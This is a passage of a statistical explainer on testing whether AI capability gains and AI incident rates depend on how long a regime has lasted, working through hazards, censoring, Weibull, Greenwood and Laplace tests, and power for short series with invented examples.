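# Testing whether AI progress and incident rates depend on how long a regime has lasted

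## What it means for a rate to depend on how long a regime has lasted

AI systems have improved at a fairly steady pace since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models (language models that work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year on its capability index, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models. Whether the pace has held is somewhat disputed, but suppose it has, for about two years. Is it now more likely to change than it was a year ago, less likely, or just as likely?

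Statisticians use the term "duration dependence" when the chance of an event changes with the time already elapsed. Human death rates show it, since a 90-year-old is more likely to die within the year than a 30-year-old. Radioactive decay does not, because an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute is the same however long it has existed. Economists have looked for duration dependence in unemployment and business cycles. The same statistical methods apply to AI, though its history is very short.

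### Events, spells and hazards

An event is anything with a date, such as a model taking the top score, a company reporting an accident, or one way of building AI displacing another. A spell is the time between a start event and an end event. A regime is a period in which one method of building or deploying AI systems prevails, and its age is the time since it began. The reasoning-model regime, for example, was 719 days old on 1 September 2026.

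It can be unclear when a regime ended. Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models starts with GPT-4 in March 2023 and ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, more than five months after the first reasoning models came out. The non-reasoning regime therefore lasted 18 months if it ended when reasoning models arrived, or almost 24 months if it ended with its last record-setting model.

A rate is the number of events per unit of time or use. A hazard is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. That condition makes a large difference. *Survival Analysis* (Jenkins, 2005) contrasts the probability that a newborn will die at age 12 with the hazard at that age, which is the probability that a child who has already reached 12 will die at 12.

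In an invented example, ten AI products go on sale on different dates, and each spell runs from a product's launch to its first reported incident.

| Month after launch | Products with no incident so far | First incidents this month | Hazard | Estimated share with no incident by month's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
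| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The number of incidents drops from two a month to one because fewer products remain that could have a first incident. The hazard fluctuates between 0.17 and 0.33, so there is no evidence here that the products become safer with age. Altogether there are 7 incidents in 31 product-months, or about 0.23 per product-month.

Three of the ten products had no incident before the data ended, one of them after three months on sale and two after five. Their spells are censored, meaning that they were still running when observation stopped, so the analyst knows only a lower bound on their length. The spell censored after three months is why six products in month 3, less one incident, leave four in month 4 and not five. Leaving censored spells out is a bad mistake. With the seven completed spells alone, the monthly hazard would be 0.29, 0.40, 0.33,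 0.50 and 1.00, and the products would seem to grow rapidly more dangerous purely because the analyst had excluded those that had no incident.

The last column estimates the survivor function, $S(t)$, the probability that a spell lasts longer than $t$. Hazard and survivor function carry the same information. For monthly data the hazard in month $j$ is $1 - S_j/S_{j-1}$, which for month 2 gives $1 - 0.60/0.80 = 0.25$. In continuous time the relation is

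$$S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right),$$

where $h$ is the hazard. A monthly hazard is a probability and cannot exceed 1. A continuous one is a rate, like a speed, and can.

Under the standard definition, given by Heckman (2023) in *Multistate Duration Models*, duration dependence exists wherever the hazard $h$ changes with $t$. It is positive where $h$ rises and negative where $h$ falls, and one spell can show both at different ages. If $h$ is a constant $\lambda$, then $S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, and the probability of lasting another $s$ months is $e^{-\lambda s}$ at any age. At a hazard of 0.23 a month, a product has roughly a 50% chance of three more months without an incident, whether it has been on sale for one month or four. Tests of duration dependence try to reject this constant-rate null hypothesis.

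### Three questions that sound alike

One form of dependence on duration is that a regime becomes more likely to end as it ages. In *Further Evidence on Business-Cycle Duration Dependence*, Diebold, Rudebusch and Sichel (1993) tested for this in economic expansions and contractions, using a comparison with a flat hazard, where the chance of ending does not change with age. In this report, a spell is a whole regime, so each regime supplies one observation however many models it contains. Since GPT-4, Epoch AI's division yields one completed spell and one censored spell.

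Whether the pace of gains *within* a regime changes with the regime's age is a separate question, and a single regime can supply a fair number of observations on it. Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 contain 13 reasoning models that were frontier records, meaning that each scored higher than every earlier model in its series. The pace could quicken because records come more often or because each one adds more points. Two years of steady progress are weak evidence about whether the regime is close to its end, just as a light bulb can shine with the same brightness every evening and still become more likely to fail each month.

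The two questions are hard to separate when the pace jumps. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that the publicly released models alone could fit a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model with an otherwise unchanged rate, but says that unreleased models rule this out. A single step would suggest that a new regime had begun and its age had reset to zero, while a gradual climb would be an effect of age within the old regime. The two can look much the same when there are only a handful of models on either side of the supposed step.

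The incident rate might change as a regime ages, for example because companies give their AI systems longer tasks and wider permissions. It might also change with the time since the last incident, if an accident makes people careful for some months and the care then wears off. An analyst could find either effect without the other.

### Three clocks

"Elapsed time" can therefore mean the time since the last record, the age of the regime, or calendar time. In Epoch AI's data, the latest record before 1 September 2026 belonged to Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. On 1 September, the time since the last record was therefore 84 days, while the regime age was 719 days. A new record resets the time since the last record to zero. GPT-6 Astra has since topped the index at 166, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The regime age resets only when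 a new regime begins, and calendar time never resets.

A rate can depend on the time since the last event without depending on the age of the regime, and vice versa. Suppose that companies release large models every few months, so that a new record is unlikely in the week after the last one. The hazard of a record then rises with the time since the previous record, but the first and second years of the regime may contain the same number of records. Or suppose that the average gap between records shrinks from 60 days to 30 over the life of the regime, while the hazard stays flat within each gap. Heckman's general model of repeated spells allows for both patterns, because its hazard can depend on the time spent in the current spell and on the date. It can also depend on how many spells came before ("occurrence dependence") and on how long they lasted ("lagged duration dependence").

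The effects of calendar time are the hardest to separate from those of duration. Jenkins uses the example of the local unemployment rate, which changes with the business cycle. It can make a jobseeker's chances appear to depend on how long the search has lasted when they have changed because of the economy. British Supplementary Benefit, by contrast, did depend on how long a claim had lasted, because it paid a higher rate from the 13th month. The computing power that companies use for training is like the unemployment rate, since it grows over calendar time whatever the regime. Within one regime, age is the date minus the starting date, so release dates from the reasoning period alone cannot separate the effects of age and calendar time, however many there are. Separating them requires regimes with different starting dates or direct measurements of the conditions that changed.

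### Why a rate might rise, fall or stay level

The main reason to expect a rising pace is that AI systems can speed up the research that produces their successors. Better models write more of the code and run more of the experiments, so the next model arrives sooner or improves by more, and it then speeds up work on the one after. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Both figures are very uncertain, and outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Even if the estimate is right, the acceleration depends on how capable the AI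 is, and regime age is only a proxy for that.

A pace might fall because a method yields its easiest gains first. Reasoning models owe much to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards answers which pass a check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this training has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check a solution, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. If the checkable work ran out, gains would slow. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a serious limit in the coming twelve months, but that it had little confidence in this finding. Running out of checkable work would also raise the hazard of the regime ending, because developers whose method no longer produces gains have a stronger reason to look for another. Incident rates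 might fall because developers learn from failures. A developer who traces a failure to its source can repair it, and each repair leaves fewer faults.

A constant rate is also plausible, though the reasons are less obvious. Many developers work on separate schedules, and when an analyst pools events from many independent sources, the combined stream tends to look memoryless even if each source keeps a regular rhythm. Opposing trends may also cancel out. Research may get harder every year while the money, chips and people devoted to it grow, and progress could then stay steady for quite a long time. Because a rate can stay level while the conditions behind it change, a level rate may not last.

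### What the available data measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI fits one statistical model to all the results. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and an AI model's expected score on it rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability passes that difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, likens the approach to item response theory, which estimates the ability of exam candidates and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The method allows comparisons over several years, even though individual benchmarks become too easy. Epoch AI fixed the scale arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rate of 14 points a year is therefore meaningless by itself, but it is informative that this rate is more than twice a rate of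 6 points a year.

METR's time horizon has a more tangible unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. It does not measure how long the AI itself works. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the definition formally. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that a given AI solves a task that takes a skilled person time $t$. The 50% horizon is the $t$ at which $p(t) = 0.5$. METR's original method assumes that

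$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t,$$

and since the left side is zero at 50%, the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. For GPT-4 it is about 4 minutes.

The human times come from software engineers who were timed on the tasks, typically with about four attempts per task. METR had no usable timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. All the tasks are software work that a program can score, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that performance on them greatly overstates what AI can do in real research jobs. This objection matters most for duration dependence if the gap between benchmark and job performance changes over time, as Naam believes it does, because a constant gap would not affect the trend.

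What counts as a "constant" pace depends on which of these measures is used. When the ECI appeared, Epoch AI observed that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. By that conversion, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. A constant pace on the time horizon usually means a constant doubling time, but successive doublings may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian find that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

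Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, largely from the news, and group reports of the same incident. They include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. They give dates and descriptions but generally not exposure, which is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. If reports rise from 10 to 20 while use rises from one million agent runs to four million, the rate per run halves even though the count doubles.

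## How a constant rate is tested against one that changes with time

The right test depends on whether the data are spell lengths, event times within one regime, or scores on known dates. In each case the analyst computes a p-value, the probability of getting data at least this far from what a constant rate predicts if the rate is constant. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence against a constant rate. With only eight events or ten spells, the standard formulas can give a badly wrong p-value.

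### Lengths of spells

The usual starting point is the Weibull hazard,

$$h(t) = \lambda k t^{k-1},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall level and the shape $k$ sets the direction. At $k = 1$ the hazard is constant. Doubling the elapsed time multiplies it by $2^{k-1}$, so the hazard doubles if $k = 2$ and falls by about 30% if $k = 0.5$.

Analysts estimate $k$ by maximum likelihood, meaning that they choose the values of $\lambda$ and $k$ under which the observed spells would have been most probable. As Diebold and colleagues set out, a completed spell contributes the probability density of ending exactly when it did, which is $h(t)S(t)$. A censored spell contributes only $S(t)$, the probability of lasting at least that long. For the Weibull hazard, $S(t) = e^{-\lambda t^k}$, and the logarithm of the likelihood is

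$$\ln L = \sum_i \delta_i\left[\ln\lambda + \ln k + (k-1)\ln t_i\right] - \lambda\sum_i t_i^{k},$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 for a completed spell and 0 for a censored one. The analyst maximises this once with $k$ free and once with $k$ fixed at 1, and doubles the difference. If the null is true and the sample is large, the result exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

Seven of the ten invented AI products from the previous section had a first incident, and we place each incident in the middle of its month. The best estimate of $k$ is 1.21, which would mean that the hazard rises by about 16% whenever the time on sale doubles. But the doubled difference in log-likelihood is only 0.32 (p = 0.57), so these data are compatible with a constant hazard.

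The Cox-Oakes test reaches the same null by a shorter route, because it does not require an estimate of $k$. It measures how steeply the log-likelihood slopes at $k = 1$. The version for censored data in Bothma, Cockeran and colleagues (2020), *Kaplan-Meier based tests for exponentiality in the presence of censoring*, simplifies to

$$C = d + \sum_i \delta_i \ln y_i - \sum_i y_i \ln y_i,$$

where $d$ is the number of completed spells and $y_i$ is the length of spell $i$ multiplied by the estimated constant hazard, $d/\sum t_i$. A positive $C$ points to a rising hazard and a negative one to a falling hazard. For the ten products, $C$ is 1.6 with a standard error of 3.0, and the p-value is 0.59.

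If the analyst had dated each incident to the end of its month instead, $C$ would be 3.7 and the p-value 0.21. Rounding up removes the very short spells, and a rising hazard also produces a shortage of them. When spells last only a few months, it's worth finding the exact dates.

A minimum length in the definition of a spell causes a similar problem. The committee that dates American business cycles would be very unlikely to recognise a contraction of less than six months, so Diebold and colleagues subtracted a minimum duration from every spell before fitting their hazards. AI regimes probably need the same treatment, since nobody would call a method that prevailed for three weeks a regime.

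#### Hazards that rise and then fall

A Weibull hazard can only rise throughout or fall throughout. The same is true of the exponential-linear hazard, $h(t) = e^{\beta_0 + \beta_1 t}$, which changes by a fixed percentage each month. Diebold and colleagues thought this restriction unjustified for business cycles and added a squared term:

$$h(t) = \exp(\beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 t^2).$$

If $\beta_1$ is positive and $\beta_2$ negative, the hazard rises to a peak at $t = -\beta_1/(2\beta_2)$ and then declines. With $\beta_1 = 0.2$ and $\beta_2 = -0.005$, for example, the hazard at 20 months is 7.4 times its starting value, and by 40 months it has returned to that value. A Weibull or exponential-linear hazard fitted to spells spread over those 40 months averages the rise and the fall, so an analyst may well find an almost flat line and miss the hazard's strong dependence on duration.

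With the more flexible hazard, a constant rate means that $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both zero, so twice the difference in log-likelihood must exceed 5.99, rather than 3.84, to reject it. If $\beta_2$ is negative, the fitted hazard falls so fast at long durations that some spells would never end. Diebold and colleagues therefore treat the curve as an approximation that holds only over the range of durations observed.

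All these tests assume that the spells are independent, that they share one hazard function, and that censoring is unrelated to the risk of the event. The second assumption would fail if there were hidden differences between products, and the third would fail if companies withdrew products that seemed about to cause an accident.

#### How uneven the spells are

When no spell is censored, the analyst can measure how much the lengths vary. Under a constant hazard the standard deviation of the lengths equals their mean, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 1. For Weibull spells it is about 0.5 when $k = 2$ and about 2.2 when $k = 0.5$. A rising hazard makes lengths more alike because few spells end early and few last very long.

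Greenwood's statistic contains the same information in another form. Divide each of $n$ gaps by their total length, square the shares and add them up:

$$G = \frac{\sum x_i^2}{\left(\sum x_i\right)^2}.$$

$G$ is $1/n$ if all the gaps are equal and approaches 1 if a single gap takes up almost all the time. Its expected value under a constant rate is $2/(n+1)$, which follows from the moments Royen (2010) derives in *The distribution of the square sum of Dirichlet random variables*. The coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{nG - 1}$, so for a given $n$ the two statistics rank datasets in the same order.

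Greenwood proposed the statistic in 1946, and epidemiologists have used it to look for clusters of events. *Exact and arbitrarily accurate non-parametric two-sample tests based on rank spacings* (2020) reports simulations in which it was more powerful than three popular alternatives. Its advantage was greatest when the gaps between events were more regular than chance would produce.

### Dates of events within one regime

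To find out whether records or incidents come faster as a regime ages, the analyst can ignore the gaps and look at where the events fall in the window of observation. Suppose there are $n$ events between day 0 and day $\tau$. Under a constant rate, their dates are like $n$ points scattered at random over the window, so their average should lie near the midpoint. The Laplace test divides the distance from the midpoint by its standard error:

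$$L = \frac{\bar t - \tau/2}{\tau/\sqrt{12n}}.$$

A value above 1.96 means the events fall significantly late in the window, so the rate has risen. A value below −1.96 means the rate has fallen.

The power-law process models a trend by setting the rate at regime age $t$ to $\lambda b t^{b-1}$. The Weibull hazard has the same formula, but its $t$ is the time since the last event. The estimate of $b$ is $n/\sum\ln(\tau/t_i)$, and $b = 1$ means no trend. If there is no trend, $2\sum\ln(\tau/t_i)$ has exactly a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, so the test based on it does not need a large sample. Reliability engineers call this the Military Handbook test. According to *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (Lindqvist, 2006), it is the best test against a power-law trend, and the Laplace test is the best against a rate that grows by a constant percentage.

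These formulas require a window whose start and end do not depend on the events. An analyst who starts the window at the regime's first model should not count that model as an event, and one who ends it at the latest record must leave that record out of the average. It's usually better to run the window up to the date of the data, because the time since the last event is also evidence. Kvaløy and Lindqvist (2018) explain in *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data* that leaving it out can seriously bias a trend test.

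Both tests can miss a rate that falls and then rises, for the same reason that a Weibull hazard misses a hump. Kvaløy and Lindqvist describe a loading machine in a Swedish mine that failed 36 times in 2,000 hours. Its failures bunched near the beginning and the end, so the average failure time was close to the midpoint and the Laplace statistic was only 0.6, which is not significant. A modified test that measures how far each failure lies from the middle of the window found a significant pattern. But the analyst must choose the turning point in advance, because picking it from the data invalidates the p-value. The same problem arises when testing for a break at an unknown date.

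### Regular gaps are not a trend

A rate can depend on the time since the last event and still show no trend. For example, if buses arrive every ten minutes, the chance of one arriving in the next minute is close to 0 just after a bus has left and close to 1 nine minutes later.

The two invented series below each have eight events in a 720-day window. The events divide the window into nine gaps, counting the stretches before the first event and after the last. If the rate is constant, Greenwood's test statistic has the same distribution for these nine gaps as for nine complete spells.

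| | Regular, no trend | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which events happen | 40, 150, 220, 340, 400, 490, 540, 640 | 190, 370, 450, 540, 570, 640, 660, 710 |
| Gaps in days | 40, 110, 70, 120, 60, 90, 50, 100, 80 | 190, 180, 80, 90, 30, 70, 20, 50, 10 |
| Greenwood's statistic (0.200 expected) | 0.123 | 0.177 |
| p-value, Greenwood | 0.002 | well above 0.05 |
| Average event day (360 expected) | 352.5 | 516.25 |
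| Laplace statistic | −0.10 | 2.13 |
| p-value, Laplace | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Power-law estimate of $b$ | 1.03 | 2.49 |

In the regular series, every gap is between 40 and 120 days. Greenwood's test strongly rejects a constant rate, but the Laplace test does not, because there are about as many events early in the window as late. In the trending series, events become markedly more frequent over time. The Laplace test rejects a constant rate, while Greenwood's statistic is about half a standard deviation below its expected value under a constant rate.

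Greenwood's test cannot detect the trend because it ignores the order of the gaps. If the nine gaps of the trending series came in the order 80, 20, 190, 50, 90, 10, 180, 30, 70, Greenwood's statistic would still be 0.177, but the average event day would drop from 516 to 369 and the Laplace statistic from 2.13 to 0.12. A strong enough trend will also raise Greenwood's statistic, because the trend produces both very long and very short gaps, so a high value alone does not show that events cluster.

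The result for the trending series also depends heavily on when the window starts. If the analyst started the regime at day 180 instead, the eight events would be the same, but the Laplace statistic would fall to 1.20 and the p-value would rise to 0.23.

These two departures correspond to two of the clocks in the previous section. Lindqvist describes a model in which the rate at regime age $t$ can depend on both:

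$$\text{rate}(t) = \exp\left(\beta_0 + \beta_1\, g_1(t) + \beta_2\, g_2(t - t_{\text{last}})\right),$$

where $t_{\text{last}}$ is the date of the last event and the analyst chooses the functions $g_1$ and $g_2$. If $\beta_1$ is zero, the regime's age has no effect, though the gaps may still be regular or clustered. If $\beta_2$ is zero, there may be a trend, but the time since the last event is irrelevant. The rate is constant only if both are zero.

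#### When irregular gaps distort a trend test

The Laplace test's null hypothesis is that events occur independently at a constant rate, so the gaps between them vary only by chance. Clustered events can therefore produce a false alarm. A single burst late in the window can pull the average event time well past the midpoint, even if bursts are equally likely at any time. When gaps are more regular than chance would produce, the average stays close to the midpoint, so the Laplace statistic understates the evidence for a real trend.

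In 1974, Lewis and Robinson proposed correcting the Laplace statistic by dividing it by the coefficient of variation of the gaps. Kvaløy and Lindqvist apply this correction to data on recurring cycles of small-bowel activity in 19 people, with 80 complete cycles in total. The cycles are quite regular, with a coefficient of variation of 0.533, so the correction raises the statistic from 1.95 to 3.67 and lowers the p-value from 0.051 to 0.00024.

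When Lindqvist fitted a model of the same data that allows for both regular gaps and a trend, the p-value for the trend was 0.041, about 170 times as large as the other corrected figure. Both methods are respectable, so the smaller figure should not be taken at face value. The estimated trend was also weaker in this model, with $b$ at 1.14, compared with 1.45 in a model that ignored the regularity of the gaps.

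The Lewis-Robinson correction is less reliable for a short series, because the coefficient of variation is then only a rough estimate. In simulations, Kvaløy and Lindqvist found that the corrected test rejected a true null hypothesis slightly too often when events were few and gaps were regular. As an alternative, they suggest putting the observed gaps in every possible order and counting how many orders produce an average event day as extreme as the real one.

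In the trending series, the eight gaps that end in an event can be arranged in 40,320 orders. Only 148 of these put the average event day at 516 or later. Doubling that share, to count equally strong trends in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.007. This is stronger evidence than the Laplace test's 0.03, and the shuffling test does not require the gaps to have any particular distribution. It does assume that every order is equally likely when there is no trend, which would be false if long gaps tended to follow other long gaps. Shuffling also cannot produce a low p-value for a very short series. Four gaps have only 24 orders, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.083.

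### Scores that change continuously

A capability index has a value at every date, and the analyst can test whether its growth speeds up or slows down without counting events at all. The simplest method is a regression of the score on regime age $A$ and its square:

$$\text{score} = a + bA + cA^2 + \text{error}.$$

The pace at age $A$ is $b + 2cA$, so it is constant if $c = 0$ and increases with age if $c$ is positive. To test whether $c = 0$, one divides the estimate of $c$ by its standard error and compares the result with a t-distribution with $n - 3$ degrees of freedom, since the regression estimates three coefficients from $n$ observations.

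Suppose the best score is 140 when the regime begins and 146, 154, 161 and 170 at successive half-year intervals. The estimate of $c$ is 1.4 points per year squared, so the estimated pace rises from about 12 points a year at the start to 18 after two years. The ratio of the estimate to its standard error is 2.6. Five observations leave only two degrees of freedom, so the p-value is 0.12, whereas the same ratio in a large sample would give a convincing p-value of 0.008.

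Redating the start of the regime does not change the squared term's coefficient $c$ or its p-value, as long as the same models stay in the sample, because the shift only alters $a$ and $b$. For the same reason, replacing regime age with the calendar date gives an identical result, so the test can't distinguish the effect of regime age from that of calendar date within one regime.

The estimate of $c$ also depends on the scale. If the analyst enters a steadily doubling time horizon in minutes, $c$ will be strongly positive. Taking logarithms first turns the curve into a straight line.

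The method also assumes that the errors are independent and have constant variance around the fitted curve. Frontier records are unlikely to satisfy this. Each record must beat the last, so a model well above the trend keeps the frontier above the trend until other models catch up. Neighbouring errors are therefore similar, the data contain less information than the same number of independent points would, and the regression tends to give p-values that are too small.

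### Simulating the null when samples are small

Most of these tests rely on approximations that become accurate as the sample grows, but some need much larger samples than others. The Laplace test is among those that need the smallest. For the trending series, its exact p-value is 0.032 and the normal approximation gives 0.033.

Greenwood's statistic is among those that the normal approximation fits worst. In *Modified Greenwood statistic and its application for statistical testing*, Skowronek, Arendarczyk and colleagues (2024) note that it converges to a normal distribution very slowly and that the approximation is of limited value for setting critical values. The approximation they give treats $\sqrt n\,(nG/2 - 1)$ as standard normal. For the regular series this is −1.34, which gives a p-value of 0.18, while the exact p-value is 0.002. (For nine gaps and $G$ up to 1/8, the exact probability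 of a value this low or lower is $\frac{\pi^4}{24}\cdot\frac{8!}{3}\left(G-\frac19\right)^4$. This is 0.001 here, and the two-sided test doubles it.) Even nine perfectly equal gaps would only reach −1.5, and under this approximation at least 16 gaps are needed before even perfect regularity is significant at the 5% level.

The normal approximation for the coefficient of variation gives yet another p-value for the same series, 0.04, although the two statistics contain the same information and have the same exact p-value. The approximation is conservative even in larger samples. Anis and Basu (2012), in *Tests for exponentiality against NBUE alternatives*, simulated 100,000 datasets with a constant hazard. A test that should have rejected 5% of them rejected 3.0% with 35 spells per dataset and 3.7% with 100.

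The likelihood tests for spells are also approximate. Diebold and colleagues used large-sample p-values for groups of as few as nine spells, and p-values from such small groups are probably best read as rough guides.

The remedy is to simulate many datasets in which the null is true and count how often they are as extreme as the real one. For complete gaps, this only requires drawing $n$ gaps from an exponential distribution (the distribution of spells with a constant hazard), computing $G$, and repeating 9,999 times. The distribution can have any mean because $G$ depends only on each gap's share of the total. If 19 of the simulated values are as low as the observed one, the one-sided p-value is (19 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.002. Royen has also published exact critical values for 10 to 100 gaps.

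Censored spells take more care, since the distribution of the test statistic depends on how the censoring works. Bothma and colleagues use these steps:

1. Estimate the constant hazard by dividing the number of completed spells by the total time observed.
2. Draw a new length for every spell from an exponential distribution with that hazard.
3. Draw a censoring time for every spell from the estimated distribution of censoring times, and cut the spell off there if it has not yet ended.
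4. Estimate the hazard again from the simulated data, compute the test statistic, and repeat from step 2.

The third step can often be simpler with AI products or models. If observations are censored only because the data end on a certain date, the analyst knows the longest time each product could have been observed and can use that instead of drawing it at random.

For the squared-age regression, the equivalent is to fit a straight line, repeatedly add simulated errors to it, and refit the curve each time. The simulated errors should resemble the real ones, including any similarity between neighbouring errors. Drawing the residuals in blocks of consecutive observations can preserve this similarity, but a dozen models provide few blocks. For incident counts, the simulation must also reproduce changes in how much people use the systems.

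Even when p-values are simulated, the result can depend on which test the analyst chooses. Bothma and colleagues ran ten tests of a constant hazard on the same records of leukaemia remissions, basing each p-value on a million simulated datasets. Five of the p-values were below 0.01, the Cox-Oakes test gave 0.03, and the highest was 0.13. An analyst who tried all ten could report either a clear rejection or no significant result, so it's important to choose a test before looking at the data.

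## How large an effect a short series can reveal

A test that finds no trend in a short series may have had little chance of finding one. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level,

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{|\text{effect}|}{\text{standard error}} - 1.96\right),$$

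where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Since $\Phi(0.84)$ is 0.80, the effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors in size before the test will usually find it.

### Completed spells

*Maximum likelihood estimation of the Weibull distribution with reduced bias* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2022) gives the large-sample variance of the estimated Weibull shape as $6k^2/(\pi^2 n)$ for $n$ completed spells. The standard error of $\ln k$ is therefore $\sqrt6/(\pi\sqrt n)$, or $0.78/\sqrt n$, whatever the true $k$. A constant hazard means $\ln k = 0, so detecting a departure from it with 80% power requires $|\ln k|$ to be at least $2.80 \times 0.78/\sqrt n$.

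| Completed spells | Rising hazard: $k$ needed | Hazard when elapsed time doubles | Falling hazard: $k$ needed | Hazard when elapsed time doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.66 | × 3.2 | 0.38 | × 0.65 |
| 9 | 2.07 | × 2.1 | 0.48 | × 0.70 |
| 20 | 1.63 | × 1.5 | 0.61 | × 0.77 |
| 50 | 1.36 | × 1.3 | 0.73 | × 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.24 | × 1.2 | 0.80 | × 0.87 |

The table applies equally to spells measured in days or decades, because the distribution of the estimate depends only on the true shape and the number of spells. Truong, Mphekgwana and Pal (2025) prove this in *A revisit to maximum likelihood estimation of Weibull model parameters*.

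AI has had one completed spell and one censored spell since then, far fewer than the nine in each of Diebold and colleagues' smallest groups. We can infer nothing about $k$ from the completed spell, because a hazard that was low throughout could equally well produce a long spell. The censored spell adds very little information.

#### Where the formula fails

The formula agrees quite well with published simulations for falling hazards and large samples, but it is much too optimistic for rising hazards and small samples.

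| Completed spells | True $k$ | Power by the formula | Simulated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 31% | 17–18% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 50% | 29–36% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 75% | 58–69% |
| about 45 of 50 | 1.2 | 35% | 29–30% |
| about 45 of 50 | 0.8 | 48% | 50–51% |
| about 90 of 100 | 1.2 | 60% | 55–56% |
| about 90 of 100 | 0.8 | 77% | 77–78% |

The first three rows come from Anis and Basu, who ran several one-sided tests, so the formula for those rows uses 1.645 instead of 1.96. The other rows are Bothma and colleagues' results for the Cox-Oakes test with 10% of the spells censored. The formula also roughly matches their simulations with 30% censoring if $n$ counts only the completed spells. For $k = 0.8$ and about 35 completed spells out of 50, the formula gives 39% and the simulations gave 40–41%.

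The main problem at small $n$ is that the estimate of $k$ tends to be too high. Makalic and Schmidt put the bias at about $1.38k/n$. In their simulations with ten spells and a constant hazard, the estimates averaged 1.17 and had a standard deviation of 0.35. Under the formula, any estimate above 1.62 from ten spells counts as significant. This should happen 2.5% of the time under a constant hazard, but if the estimates are roughly lognormal, it happens about 10% of the time. Holding the rate to 2.5% requires a higher cut-off, which raises the $k$ needed for 80% power from 2.0 to about 2.3. With 20 spells, the needed $k$ rises only from 1.63 to 1.70. With five, it is probably well above 3.

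Makalic and Schmidt correct the estimate by subtracting its estimated bias, which cuts the mean squared error with ten spells from 0.151 to 0.090. The correction is worth making to get a better estimate, but it does not increase the test's power. It multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so a cut-off set to give the intended false-positive rate shrinks in proportion, and the test rejects exactly the same datasets as before.

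The choice of test can decide the result when there are few regimes. Suppose five regimes lasted 4, 7, 9, 12 and 18 months. The estimate of the Weibull shape parameter $k$ is 2.26, and $\ln 2.26$ is 2.3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.02. The likelihood-ratio test gives 0.05. But Greenwood's statistic is 0.246 for these spells, and its exact two-sided p-value is 0.22. *Inferences On The Parameters Of The Weibull Distribution* (Thoman, 1969) gives exact confidence intervals for $k$ in samples this small, along with the power of the corresponding test, and *Inference for the Weibull Distribution* (Scholz, 2015) supplies R code for such intervals.

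Some tests designed for censored data also have the wrong false-alarm rate in small samples. *A maximum-mean-discrepancy goodness-of-fit test for censored data* (2018) reports this problem for two of the tests it compares, in simulations with 30 spells and 30% censoring.

#### Which ages and which direction

Tests on two datasets with the same number of completed spells can differ a lot in power. Kohansal and Rezakhah (2018), in *Testing Exponentiality Based on Rényi Entropy With Progressively Type-II Censored Data*, simulated 30 spells, observed only five to the end, and tested at the 10% level. When they dropped 25 spells at random after the first one ended and followed the remaining four to completion, their test detected $k = 2$ in 89% of simulations. When they followed all 30 but stopped at the fifth ending, it detected $k = 2$ in only 49%. The second design captures only the five shortest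 spells and gives no information about the hazard at later ages. Data on AI products launched within the past year are limited in much the same way.

The same simulations show that a test can be good at detecting a rising hazard but nearly useless at detecting a falling one. With five completed spells and a hazard that fell steeply ($k = 0.5$), Kohansal and Rezakhah's two tests rejected a constant hazard only 2–6% of the time, less often than the 10% expected if the hazard were constant. With 15 of 30 spells completed, the new test detected the fall in 31–61% of simulations, depending on the pattern of censoring, and the older test in at most 6%. An analyst who expects incident rates to fall as developers learn should check that the chosen test can detect a fall.

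### Counts, dates and scores

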